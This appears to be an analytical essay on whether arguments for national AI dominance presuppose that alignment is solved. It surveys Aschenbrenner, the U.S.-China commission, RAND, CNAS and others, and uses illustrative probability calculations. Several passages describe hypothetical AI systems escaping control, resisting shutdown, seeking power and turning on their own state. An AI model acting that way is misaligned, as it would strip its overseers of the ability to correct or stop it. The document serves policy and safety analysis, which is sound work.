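# Whether claims of national AGI dominance presuppose that alignment is solved

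## The claim that superintelligence would make one state dominant, and what it takes for granted

Many writers on artificial intelligence and international politics hold that the first state to build a superintelligent AI system would dominate all the others. They argue that the system would do scientific and military research so much faster than people can that its owner's armed forces would outclass every rival's within a few years, before anyone could catch up. This idea drives much of the talk of an AI race between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

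A superintelligence would plan and act by itself, so its abilities would add to a state's power only if it did what the state wanted. Getting an AI system to do what people want is the alignment problem, which remains unsolved for systems far more capable than their makers. The argument for dominance may therefore require a solution that does not exist yet. Whether it requires one depends on how strong a claim its proponents are making and how much alignment a state would need to become dominant.

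### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The usual account of how AGI would lead to ASI is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one.

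The argument for dominance mostly concerns ASI, though people often speak of a race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on ASI in *The Manhattan Trap* because they think a state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case developing it first would matter less.

Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system acting for itself. The lead required is large and changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may take much more than the ability to threaten destruction.

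Decisive military advantage is a narrower idea, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival's armed forces, including its nuclear deterrent. A state could have that and still fall short of domination. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but, in his view, didn't get the political result it wanted in any of them.

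Two kinds of alignment matter here. An intent-aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want, while an ethically aligned system acts on good values and may refuse its operators. Capability is controllable when the operators can direct, limit and stop it, whatever the system's goals, so a system can be controlled without being aligned. Loss of control means that operators can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Capture means that command of the system passes to its developers or to a faction inside the state, which the system may then obey perfectly well.

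The "dominance claim" is that the first state to develop superintelligence will dominate the others. The "control assumption" is the premise, stated or not, that the system will stay under human command and serve that state's government.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known version of the dominance claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published on June 4, 2024, forecast that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, according to Kannegieter's (2024) summary for the security-law site *Lawfare*. The essay makes its military argument in a chapter on why "the free world must prevail". The central sentence of that argument is that "those who have [superintelligence] will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

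In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner begins by imagining billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than their best human counterparts, researching military technology day and night. He expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to replaying the twentieth century at that speed, going from horses, rifles and trenches to tank armies in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons.

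Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead is worth in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the technology gap at 20 to 30 years and concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of weapons development, so his conclusion is only as reliable as the guess about how much progress would speed up.

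He then adds industry and nuclear weapons. Once robots replace labor, he thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year, and the leader could build interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile forces, and interceptors could outnumber incoming missiles by thousands to one. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he finds it plausible that a lead of mere months would do, since the first superintelligences might disable a rival's military by hacking alone. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow all this down. (He also wants a lead because he thinks it would buy time for safety work.)

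The Gulf War illustrates well what a gap in technology can do to an army without nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner recognizes that he needs a further argument for opponents that have them. But stealth aircraft and guided bombs also have no aims of their own, so the coalition could command its better weapons simply by having them. The war is therefore no evidence about a weapon that a state might possess but be unable to command.

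### Four conditions

For a state's superintelligence to make that state dominant, at least four things have to hold:

1. The system does what its operators intend.
2. The operators answer to the government.
3. The system will carry out a bid for dominance.
4. Its capability becomes power before rivals respond.

In the chapter *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner openly calls reliable control of AI much smarter than humans an unsolved technical problem, though he expects people to solve it. Human feedback works on current systems because humans can judge the output, but he argues that it would fail on a million lines of code in a language the system had invented. He treats the choice of values as separate from the primary problem, which is that nobody knows how to instill any chosen behavior in a vastly superhuman system, including honesty and following instructions. He is therefore mainly asking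 for intent alignment, meaning that the system does what its operators intend. He expects military systems to depend on it, and his examples of failure range from a drone swarm that oversteps its rules of engagement to something like a robot rebellion.

A state that lost control of its ASI would lose its advantage and could itself be overpowered. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they observe that anyone who believes ASI could overwhelm the great powers' militaries must also accept that it could overwhelm the state that built it. Rendall and colleagues make the same point in terms of international relations. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but an ASI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

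An obedient AI system serves the state only if the people giving it orders are loyal to the state. In *The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner finds it quite plausible that the chief executive of a private laboratory could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government. The executive wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner also worries about unvetted employees. He proposes a government-led project with a proper chain of command, which he expected by 2027 or 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of his forecasts, found no voluntary merger of the laboratories and no trillions from Congress, though some of his deadlines had not yet passed. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a government project would solve the problem, because the few people in charge of it would hold the same decisive advantage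 over their fellow citizens.

An ethically aligned system could be loyal to a lawful government and still refuse to help it dominate other states. Intent alignment more or less rules out such a refusal. Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Such a system might protect democracy at home but refuse to help with a surprise attack on another country's deterrent.

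It is also unclear whether anyone would order the attack. In Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the factors that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an artificial system, such as their wariness of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. He may well be right about a system acting for itself, but if the system waits for orders, the people who give them would still have that human caution. Aschenbrenner himself hopes that the United States can avoid war by making rivals an offer once it is clear that it will win. It would promise them noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation. Even that offer works only if rivals believe that the system would act if they refused.

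The remaining condition is a decisive military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman say requires a leap in capability that is very rapid and undermines nuclear deterrence. A more gradual gain would give other states time to build their own system or to interfere. Some analysts doubt that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could undermine deterrence in time.

### What "presuppose" can mean

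Sentences have presuppositions and so do arguments, and it helps to take them separately.

To find what a sentence presupposes, philosophers of language deny it and check what is still taken for granted. Someone who says "Her brother lives in Lyon" takes for granted that she has a brother, and so does someone who says "Her brother does not live in Lyon", so her having a brother is a presupposition. "She lives in Lyon" entails that she lives in France but doesn't presuppose it, because someone who denies the sentence is not committed to her living in France.

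The claim "China's superintelligence will make China dominant" and its denial both take for granted that some superintelligence is China's. Strictly, this commits the speaker to very little, because a possessive can stand for almost any relation. Iceland does not control Iceland's volcanoes, and a superintelligence could be China's only in the sense that Chinese engineers built it on Chinese soil. But listeners tend to infer whatever relation makes sense of the rest of the sentence, and in a sentence about military power that relation is control. The possessive can thus introduce the assumption of control without any argument for it.

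Aschenbrenner's "those who have it" works the same way. Someone who replies that those who have it will *not* dominate still accepts that someone will have it. Much of the actual disagreement takes this form. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, and that even ASI would struggle to overcome them. This is a serious objection to the dominance claim, but it does not address the assumption that a state could control ASI. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* concedes that governments would fight to lock everyone else out if AGI were a single "oracle and army" that completed any task "on command". It questions whether AGI will be one thing or an input to thousands of products, but not whether AGI would act "on command".

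A definition can also include the assumption that a state can control its AI. Mateusz rightly complains that advocates of racing conflate several claims: that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could build such an AI soon enough, and that racing remains its best bet once rivals react. His list doesn't include the claim that the state could control the AI. That seems to be part of the definition, since an AI that *gives a state* an advantage is already one that the state can use. He does name loss of control as a danger of the race.

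In the sense that matters more here, an argument presupposes a premise when its conclusion does not follow without it. Whether the argument for dominance presupposes that alignment is solved therefore depends on which version of the dominance claim it is meant to support.

Someone may mean only that *if* a state controls a superintelligence, it will dominate. This claim doesn't depend on anyone solving alignment. It could be true even if control were impossible, though it would then be no reason to build a superintelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats control as an open question. It sets out a plan for an American government project that would, among its priorities, continually assess whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than humans, and stay flexible enough to turn away from rapid development if it is not.

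The unconditional claim that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate depends on the state controlling the system, or on some substitute for control, such as a system whose own goals happen to favor the state. How much alignment this requires is a separate question.

The claim may also assume only some probability of controlling superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example with supposed figures. The United States is on the verge of ASI and believes that it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI instead, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance, and it rates those two as equally bad. A state that cares above all about survival therefore goes ahead, because a 10 percent risk is smaller than a 20 percent risk. The United States does not believe that alignment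 is solved in this example, and with everything else fixed, it would hold back if it put the chance of losing control above 20 percent.

Aschenbrenner's military chapter seems to claim without any condition that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage". But his alignment chapter warns that without a concerted effort nobody can guarantee that superintelligence won't go rogue, so he seems to be betting on control as a likely but uncertain outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) attributes a firmer belief to his camp, which it calls the dominance doctrine. It considers central to that doctrine the belief that operators will have the technical means to keep superintelligence under control. According to the paper, this belief separates the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine, whose adherents largely agree about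 the pace of AI progress but expect humanity to lose control.

They seem right about where the line falls. Their evidence that people on the dominance side hold the belief is weaker. They cite OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment effort, in which the company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problem, acknowledged that it might fail, and admitted that it had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI. This is optimism about a research program, which is weaker than a belief that ASI will be controllable when it arrives.

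### A chain of probabilities

If the claim is a bet, the four conditions can carry numbers. The ones below are invented, and only the method matters. Suppose that a state has built superintelligence first, and that

- the chance that the system does what its operators intend is 0.7;
- given that, the chance that the operators answer to the government is 0.8;
- given both, the chance that the system will carry out a bid for dominance is 0.8;
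- given all three, the chance that capability becomes power before rivals respond is 0.5.

The chance that all four steps hold is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.22. Someone could give each step at least even odds and still find dominance improbable. The other 0.78 covers everything from an ordinary stalemate to a coup or an escaped system, so it is not the chance that a rival wins.

The word "given" matters in that list because the four conditions are not independent, so multiplying separate estimates of them would produce the wrong answer. An obedient system is more useful to a faction that wants to seize it. A system that follows any order is less likely to refuse to help with a bid for dominance than one with ethical constraints. Most importantly, Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI would give a decisive military advantage only if capabilities rose extremely fast, which is also when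 control is hardest, because methods that worked on one generation may fail on the next, with little time to find new ones.

A second set of invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a fast and a slow intelligence explosion are equally likely, and within each case control has no further bearing on whether power arrives in time.

| | Chance that control holds | Chance that power comes before rivals respond |
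|---|---|---|
| Fast explosion | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Slow explosion | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The chance that control holds and power comes in time is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 in the fast case plus 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 in the slow one, or 0.29. Multiplying the averages, which are still 0.7 and 0.5, would give 0.35. If control holds, the chance of power in time is only about 0.41, because control holds mostly in the slow case. Replacing 0.5 with 0.41 and leaving the two middle conditions at 0.8 each lowers the chance of dominance from 0.22 to about 0.19. The drop is modest with these numbers but would be larger if speed did more damage to control. A strategist who assumes a fast explosion when estimating the military payoff and a slow one when estimating the odds of control will overrate the chance of dominance, even if neither estimate is wrong.

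## How national-security writing treats the control assumption

Someone who doubts that a state could control its superintelligence can treat control as a condition of the advantage, so that a state that loses control gets no advantage at all. Alternatively, they can treat loss of control as a side risk to weigh against an advantage that the state gets anyway.

The expected value of building a superintelligence depends on whether a strategist treats control as a condition of the advantage or loss of control as a side risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a controlled superintelligence is worth 100 to its state, an uncontrolled one is worth −100, and the chance of control is 0.7. If control is a condition, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40. A strategist who treats loss of control as a side risk counts the full 100 and subtracts 0.3 × 100, which gives 70. The second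 calculation is wrong because it counts the advantage even in cases where nobody controls the system, and the error grows as control becomes less likely. At even odds, the state's expected gain from building is zero, but the second calculation still gives 50.

People who write for governments rarely do sums like these, so one has to infer their view of control from their wording.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

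The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* puts AGI first among the ten recommendations that the commissioners consider most important. The report, which all 12 commissioners voted for, recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It specifically recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and direct the secretary of defense to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which moves them ahead of other orders.

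Neither step concerns safety, and the recommendation doesn't require anyone to show that the system obeys its operators, either before or after the government acquires it. This is easy to miss because the commissioners say the United States should acquire a "capability", and people normally say that a state has a capability only if it can use it.

The commission's definition of AGI makes the omission more serious. It covers systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to what most people mean by AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites the recommendation as a sign that the United States is moving toward a superintelligence race. The commission is asking for a crash program to build systems that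 even Aschenbrenner concedes nobody yet knows how to control.

The chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), suggests how the question of control dropped out. It covers AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced batteries, and claims that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". For AI, the commissioners measure the lead in advanced chips, computing power, models and data. These measures are sensible for the AI of 2024, and the benefits the chapter describes are mostly higher productivity, new products and better military data processing. A country that leads in batteries gets their benefits, and the same was roughly true of AI when the commissioners wrote. It might not be true of a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds, but the commissioners extend the claim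 to such a system without further argument.

They do understand that owning a machine differs from controlling it. The same chapter recommends that Congress consider restricting imports of advanced humanoid robots from Chinese-controlled suppliers, and of batteries and other grid equipment that someone can monitor or service remotely. An American utility could own such a battery while a company in China had access to it. The danger in that case is that a rival would control the equipment, but with superintelligence there is also the danger that no one would control the system.

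In a later working paper, *Two Loops* (2026), the commission repeats its definition of AGI but worries about a different kind of Chinese advantage. As Chinese manufacturers deploy open AI models, they generate industrial data that improves later models, which might give China an edge even without the best chips. That edge would come from many ordinary systems in many workplaces. It would depend much less on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and would fall well short of world domination.

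The best evidence of what the commissioners behind the 2024 recommendation think about control is an Axios interview with two of them, *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The reporter asked Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, how he had factored in the concern that humans could lose control of AGI, and whether he thought the concern was real. "I would rather have the United States government with this capability," he said, adding that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. Kuiken explained which government he would prefer to have in control of AGI, but did not address whether humans could control it.

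He added that there are "definitely risks along the way" and that people will have to confront them, so he would probably accept part of the charge. He grants that control could fail, but he would have the project deal with that as it goes rather than wait for a solution. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was asked about regulation and wasn't worried by the lack of it so far. He said he would worry more if Americans were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

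The commissioners could reply that engineering conditions don't belong in a short recommendation to Congress, and that the original Manhattan Project also began before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. I find the first point more convincing than the second, because a bomb that didn't explode would have wasted money and time, whereas if the United States built a superintelligence it couldn't control, it could end up worse off than if it had built nothing.

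### OpenAI's list of uncertainties

Even writers who know about the control problem can leave it out. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, lists twelve technical questions that AI laboratories most need to answer for governments, and none is whether an AI system will do what its state intends. The list draws on interviews with former generals, national security officials and directors of weapons laboratories. It covers deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and the ability to understand what rivals are doing. The questions include when AI will speed up militarily useful science, whether computing power will become a decisive national resource, and whether AI will be able to work out a rival's secrets from public information.

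The paper probably sets alignment aside because, as it notes at the start, the large AI companies already concentrate on alignment and safety. It addresses relations between nations instead. That is a reasonable way to choose a topic, but it is less useful as a guide for governments. A government that wants to know how much power AI will bring needs to know whether it could control the system, and the AI companies are best placed to judge that.

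In some of the paper's examples the omission does little harm. In one, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and missile submarines that the US Navy had not yet finished deploying might no longer be able to hide. A sensor is an ordinary instrument, so a navy that has one can use it. Control matters earlier, when the AI does the research, and the example assumes that the AI works faithfully on the problem its operators set.

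Their discussion of planning is harder to separate from control. Some military plans look attractive for several moves and turn out badly later. They argue that if one side's AI can look further ahead than the other's, that side "can set traps the other cannot avoid". They apply this argument to two nations, but a superintelligence would presumably also look much further ahead than the people giving it orders. A badly aligned one should therefore be able to trap its own operators in the same way.

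The paper also includes a simple strategic scenario. One nation leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI program or wait. If AI improves gradually, the weaker nation has little reason to attack, since it would lose by attacking and could tolerate the alternative. If a small lead can quickly become decisive, it has much more reason to attack. In both cases, the leader has a motive to "safely preserve that lead" because AI has uses besides defense.

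No branch of this scenario has the leader losing control of its own system. Adding one would lower the value of the lead, by an amount that depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much damage it would do. The authors do report that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts a state's loss of control, along with its dominance, among the threats that justify the deterrence regime it proposes, mutual assured AI malfunction.

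They might accept that their examples assume AI can be controlled. It would be unfair to say the same of their conclusions, since they treat decisive advantage only as a possibility and stress how little anyone knows. Jack Shanahan, a retired general they interviewed, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Such wide uncertainty surely includes whether anyone could control the system, which makes the absence of that question from the twelve all the more surprising.

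### Control as a separate hazard

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, names the danger openly. Jim Mitre, one of its vice presidents, described five problems that AGI poses for national security to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper that he had written with Joel Predd. In the testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists them as follows:

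1. AGI might suddenly produce a wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack so effective that the enemy couldn't retaliate in kind.
2. It might shift the balance of power more broadly, as armed forces adopt it at scale.
3. It might teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might become an independent actor, an artificial entity with agency of its own.
5. The pursuit of it might make the world less stable, as nations and companies race for dominance.

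Misalignment and loss of control come under the fourth problem. Mitre describes an AGI that can "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace. It might do things its designers never intended and, in the extreme case, resist being turned off because shutdown would interfere with its goals.

The first and fourth problems involve much the same skill. The wonder weapon in the first is a system extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefenses. The runaway entity in the fourth is a system good enough at programming to escape the computers meant to hold it. A system that could breach an enemy's defenses could very likely also escape. Yet Mitre treats the first problem as being about what a state might do with AGI and the fourth as being about what AGI might do by itself, and doesn't make solving the fourth a requirement for the wonder weapon.

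RAND's analysts do see connections among the five problems. In a later talk on the subject, summarized by NSI (2025), Mitre emphasized that progress on one may undermine progress on others. For example, a government that rushed to get a wonder weapon before China might skip tests that would have revealed misalignment, while one that took the time to test might let China get the weapon first. But this is a trade-off between two goals that a state could in principle achieve separately. The dependence at issue here is stricter, because a state that can't direct its AGI doesn't have a wonder weapon at all, however much it sacrificed to get one.

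Mitre's advice treats loss of control as a contingency. In the video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre (2025) wants the government to understand the technology, look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and plan for unwelcome surprises, such as a loss of control or China getting ahead. A government should plan for both, but planning what to do after losing control is different from judging whether the pathway to the weapon is open.

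He could fairly deny that he assumes control. He says only that AGI "might" give a first mover a significant advantage, and the second problem on his list weakens the dominance claim, because he thinks the history of military innovation shows that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. The list is still open to a narrower criticism, which is that someone who reads only about wonder weapons won't learn that the advantage depends on controlling the AGI.

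The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) follows a similar pattern. It reports on a forum the federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Participants discussed "no-regrets" actions, steps worth taking however AI turns out, to prepare for misuse, proliferation and possible loss of control. This approach is practical because people who disagree about how likely a loss of control is can still agree to prepare for one. It also lets them leave open how much doubt about control should lower their estimate of AGI's value to a state.

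Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that catastrophic risk is a reason to get ahead. According to the CNAS summary (2025), Drexel examines how competition between the United States and China could change the world in four areas: norms of conflict, state power, bioethics and catastrophic risks. He sees little prospect of real cooperation with China in any of them. He considers even near-equal capabilities dangerous, because they would probably cause a "race to the bottom" in norms, and concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can.

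Drexel presents China as the careless party. He worries that American caution about AI will push developing countries toward China's "disaster-prone" approach, and he wants the United States to promote a more attractive vision of AI, "focusing less on risks". But he would continue diplomacy on military AI and on AI in nuclear command, and pursue talks on AI safety more discreetly.

Drexel's argument for an American lead depends on American developers being able to control what they build, or at least to recognize in time when they can't. Wanting the more careful country in front makes sense if accidents come mainly from carelessness, but a lead is no protection against a system that nobody knows how to control, because the leader would reach that system first. Drexel might accept this, but he could also point out that he is writing about AI competition in general. The "decisive technical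 superiority" he wants for the United States is a more modest goal than domination through a single superintelligence.

### Loss of control as a way to lose power

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), also from CNAS, comes closest to treating control as a condition. Stokes assumes a world in which AGI exists or is about to, without trying to predict when it will arrive, and examines how the United States and China might gain or lose power as a result.

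Stokes argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to use it to obtain wealth, power and influence. The system would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. He allows that the conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

He then proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

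- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- political effects that follow from the rest.

The fourth mechanism includes failure of control in the same account of state power as growth and weapons. A state could build AGI first and end up weaker, a possibility that the commission's recommendation leaves out. Including it in the framework is better than listing hazards separately, because anyone who uses the framework to estimate a state's power has to consider it.

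The framework could still mislead someone who simply added up the five mechanisms. A state that lost control of its AGI might also lose the growth and new weapons from the other mechanisms, if the AGI was running the factories and the armed forces. Because the fourth mechanism, loss of control, can cancel the first three, an assessment has to discount their benefits by the chance of losing control, as well as count the harm that loss would do.

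Control gets less attention in other parts of the report. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to building it, only one has it, and both have it. These phases are defined by who possesses AGI, so a state that had built one it couldn't control would still count as possessing it, even though its rival might be in the stronger position.

The recommendations raise a similar difficulty. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". If China had built AGI without learning to control it, a stolen copy would be just as hard for Americans to control, perhaps harder, since they wouldn't know how China had trained it. The report's summary lists nine recommendations, none of them directly for work on controlling an American AGI. The closest are proposals to track the performance of frontier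 systems and to discuss AGI with China and allies through diplomatic channels.

Of these writers, Stokes has the strongest defense against the charge of assuming control. He denies that AGI automatically brings dominance, and he names loss of control as one reason it could bring weakness instead. He implies control only when he writes of "having" or "not having" AGI, as almost everyone who writes about the subject does.

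The table compares the texts by the role they give to control.

| Text | Treatment of control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024) | Absent from the recommendation. Kuiken later treats it as a side risk. | The program is for "acquiring" a capability and has no safety condition. Kuiken told Axios of "risks along the way". |
| Pruet and colleagues (2026) | Absent from the main uncertainties, though the authors mention it in surveying other work. | None of the twelve technical uncertainties is whether the system will obey. |
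| Mitre (2025) | A separate hazard and a contingency to plan for. | Wonder weapons are the first problem and artificial entities the fourth. |
| Federation of American Scientists (2026) | A separate hazard. | Loss of control appears beside misuse and proliferation. |
| CNAS (Drexel, 2025) | A side risk, and part of the case for an American lead. | Catastrophic risk is one of four areas of rivalry, and the remedy is a larger lead. |
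| CNAS (Stokes, 2026) | A way to lose power, and close to a condition of the advantage. | Misalignment or loss of control is one of five mechanisms that shift power. |

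## Who holds the advantage if the system escapes control

A state that loses control of its superintelligence loses the advantage it built the system for, but the system's abilities still exist. A December commentary from CNAS (2025) warns that superintelligence could give its designer enormous power but "could also escape human control entirely". After an escape, that power might pass to a rival state or stay with the system itself, depending mostly on when people noticed and what they could still do.

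### How the case for racing raises the risk

The point that an ASI able to defeat the great powers could also defeat its own state is one half of a longer argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman grant the premise of those who want to race, that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They argue that the risk of losing control, whatever its size, is much larger if the premise is true than if it is false:

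1. An ASI can act without people. Nuclear weapons need human operators, but much of an ASI's military value would come from its autonomy.
2. If it pursued goals that nobody intended, it could therefore use its military power against its own state. The premise makes failure as severe as it can be.
3. To give a decisive advantage, the system must also outmatch every other frontier AI system of its time, and any plausible coalition of those systems and armed forces.
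4. A system that far ahead of its competitors has probably improved extremely fast, perhaps by automating AI research.
5. Such speed makes losing control more likely, because it leaves little time to replace methods of control that stop working.

Katzke and Futerman give familiar reasons why a system might have the wrong goals. Its makers might specify the goals badly, or specify them well but train a system that learns different ones. Because power helps with almost any goal, even an error that looks harmless could give the system a reason to seek power. In the shorter version that AI Frontiers published, they add that small errors could grow into large ones as the system becomes more capable.

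A state that pulled ahead slowly would have more time to work on control, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would gain a decisive advantage. The losing states would see the result coming long in advance, and the gains would probably spread across borders.

Racing adds to the danger because it gives states a reason to move resources from control research to capabilities. Miles Brundage warns in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners.

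If an ASI that improves faster is both more likely to escape control and more harmful when it does, the two effects multiply. As an invented example, suppose the chance of losing control is 0.1 for an ASI that improves slowly and 0.5 for one that improves fast enough to be decisive, and the resulting loss would be 20 with the slow system and 100 with the fast one. The expected loss is then 2 with the slow system and 50 with the fast one, which is 25 times as much, although the chance and the size of the loss each rose only fivefold.

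On the severity of a loss of control, Katzke and Futerman say that a system able to overwhelm the great powers would threaten its own state "by definition" if it became uncontrolled. This doesn't quite follow, because the system might overwhelm them only in combination with its state's factories, bases and soldiers. An adviser might make an army three times as effective, but he wouldn't have the army's strength if he deserted. Similarly, an ASI that only designed better weapons for Americans to build and fire might be unable to defeat anybody if it went rogue.

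This objection is weak against Aschenbrenner's version of the dominance claim, in which robots build the weapons and drones do much of the fighting. The system would already be running the arsenal, and it would have more information about its own state's networks than about any other state's.

The half of the argument about likelihood shows only that a fast intelligence explosion is more dangerous than a slow one, and they could both still be fairly safe. Katzke and Futerman overstate it when they conclude that the probability of losing control "is high", because they declined to estimate that probability. Someone who thinks alignment would be easy at any speed can dismiss the argument. It is a much bigger problem for Aschenbrenner, because his military argument depends on a fast explosion, which also leaves less time to solve control.

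### Where the power would go

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will grant its users less power and absorb more power from them. He argues that the first developer of a superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all". The institute's newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) presents his findings as a correction to the assumption that the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain unprecedented power.

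For Aguirre, people control an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they couldn't do this with superintelligence on the current path. They would be contending with a system that is faster and more strategic than they are. Even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and in too complex a way for their control to mean much. Competition and commercial pressure also lead people to delegate more and more to AI and to neglect safeguards.

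He illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If a cabinet took a week to make a decision, an AI system running at that relative speed would have the equivalent of almost a year to itself. Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 435* how the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around the boss until the company more or less runs itself. Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

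Aguirre's analogy of a chief executive with well-meaning staff is persuasive about control, but less so about who benefits, since the company the staff run could go on making the chief executive rich. Similarly, a state might lose the ability to override its ASI while the ASI went on serving the state's interests and subduing its rivals. The state would have lost control by Aguirre's standard, yet other states would find it just as dominant. It would, however, have no way to correct the system if the system's aims or the state's own aims changed. To show that the state loses its advantage as well as its control, Aguirre needs his adversarial argument, which assumes that people and the system have different aims.

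He accepts that control may be possible in principle. Developers might achieve it by expanding a system's capability gradually and with extreme care, using formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what its specification requires). He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

Rendall and colleagues warn that an escaped ASI might take the top place in a new world hierarchy. Countries in earlier arms races risked falling behind or ending up at war. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a third, new risk, and call any analysis that ignores it "drastically incomplete". When a country falls behind, its rival comes out ahead, but an escaped ASI could leave every state worse off. It wouldn't have to be hostile to do so, and they quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric project, though they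 have nothing against ants.

They also point out that the usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power resemble the neorealist theory of why states do. In both cases, power and survival help with almost any other aim. A strategist who assumes that China will seek power for this reason, but that an ASI won't, needs to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that training might give an AI system different motives from those that competition gives a state.

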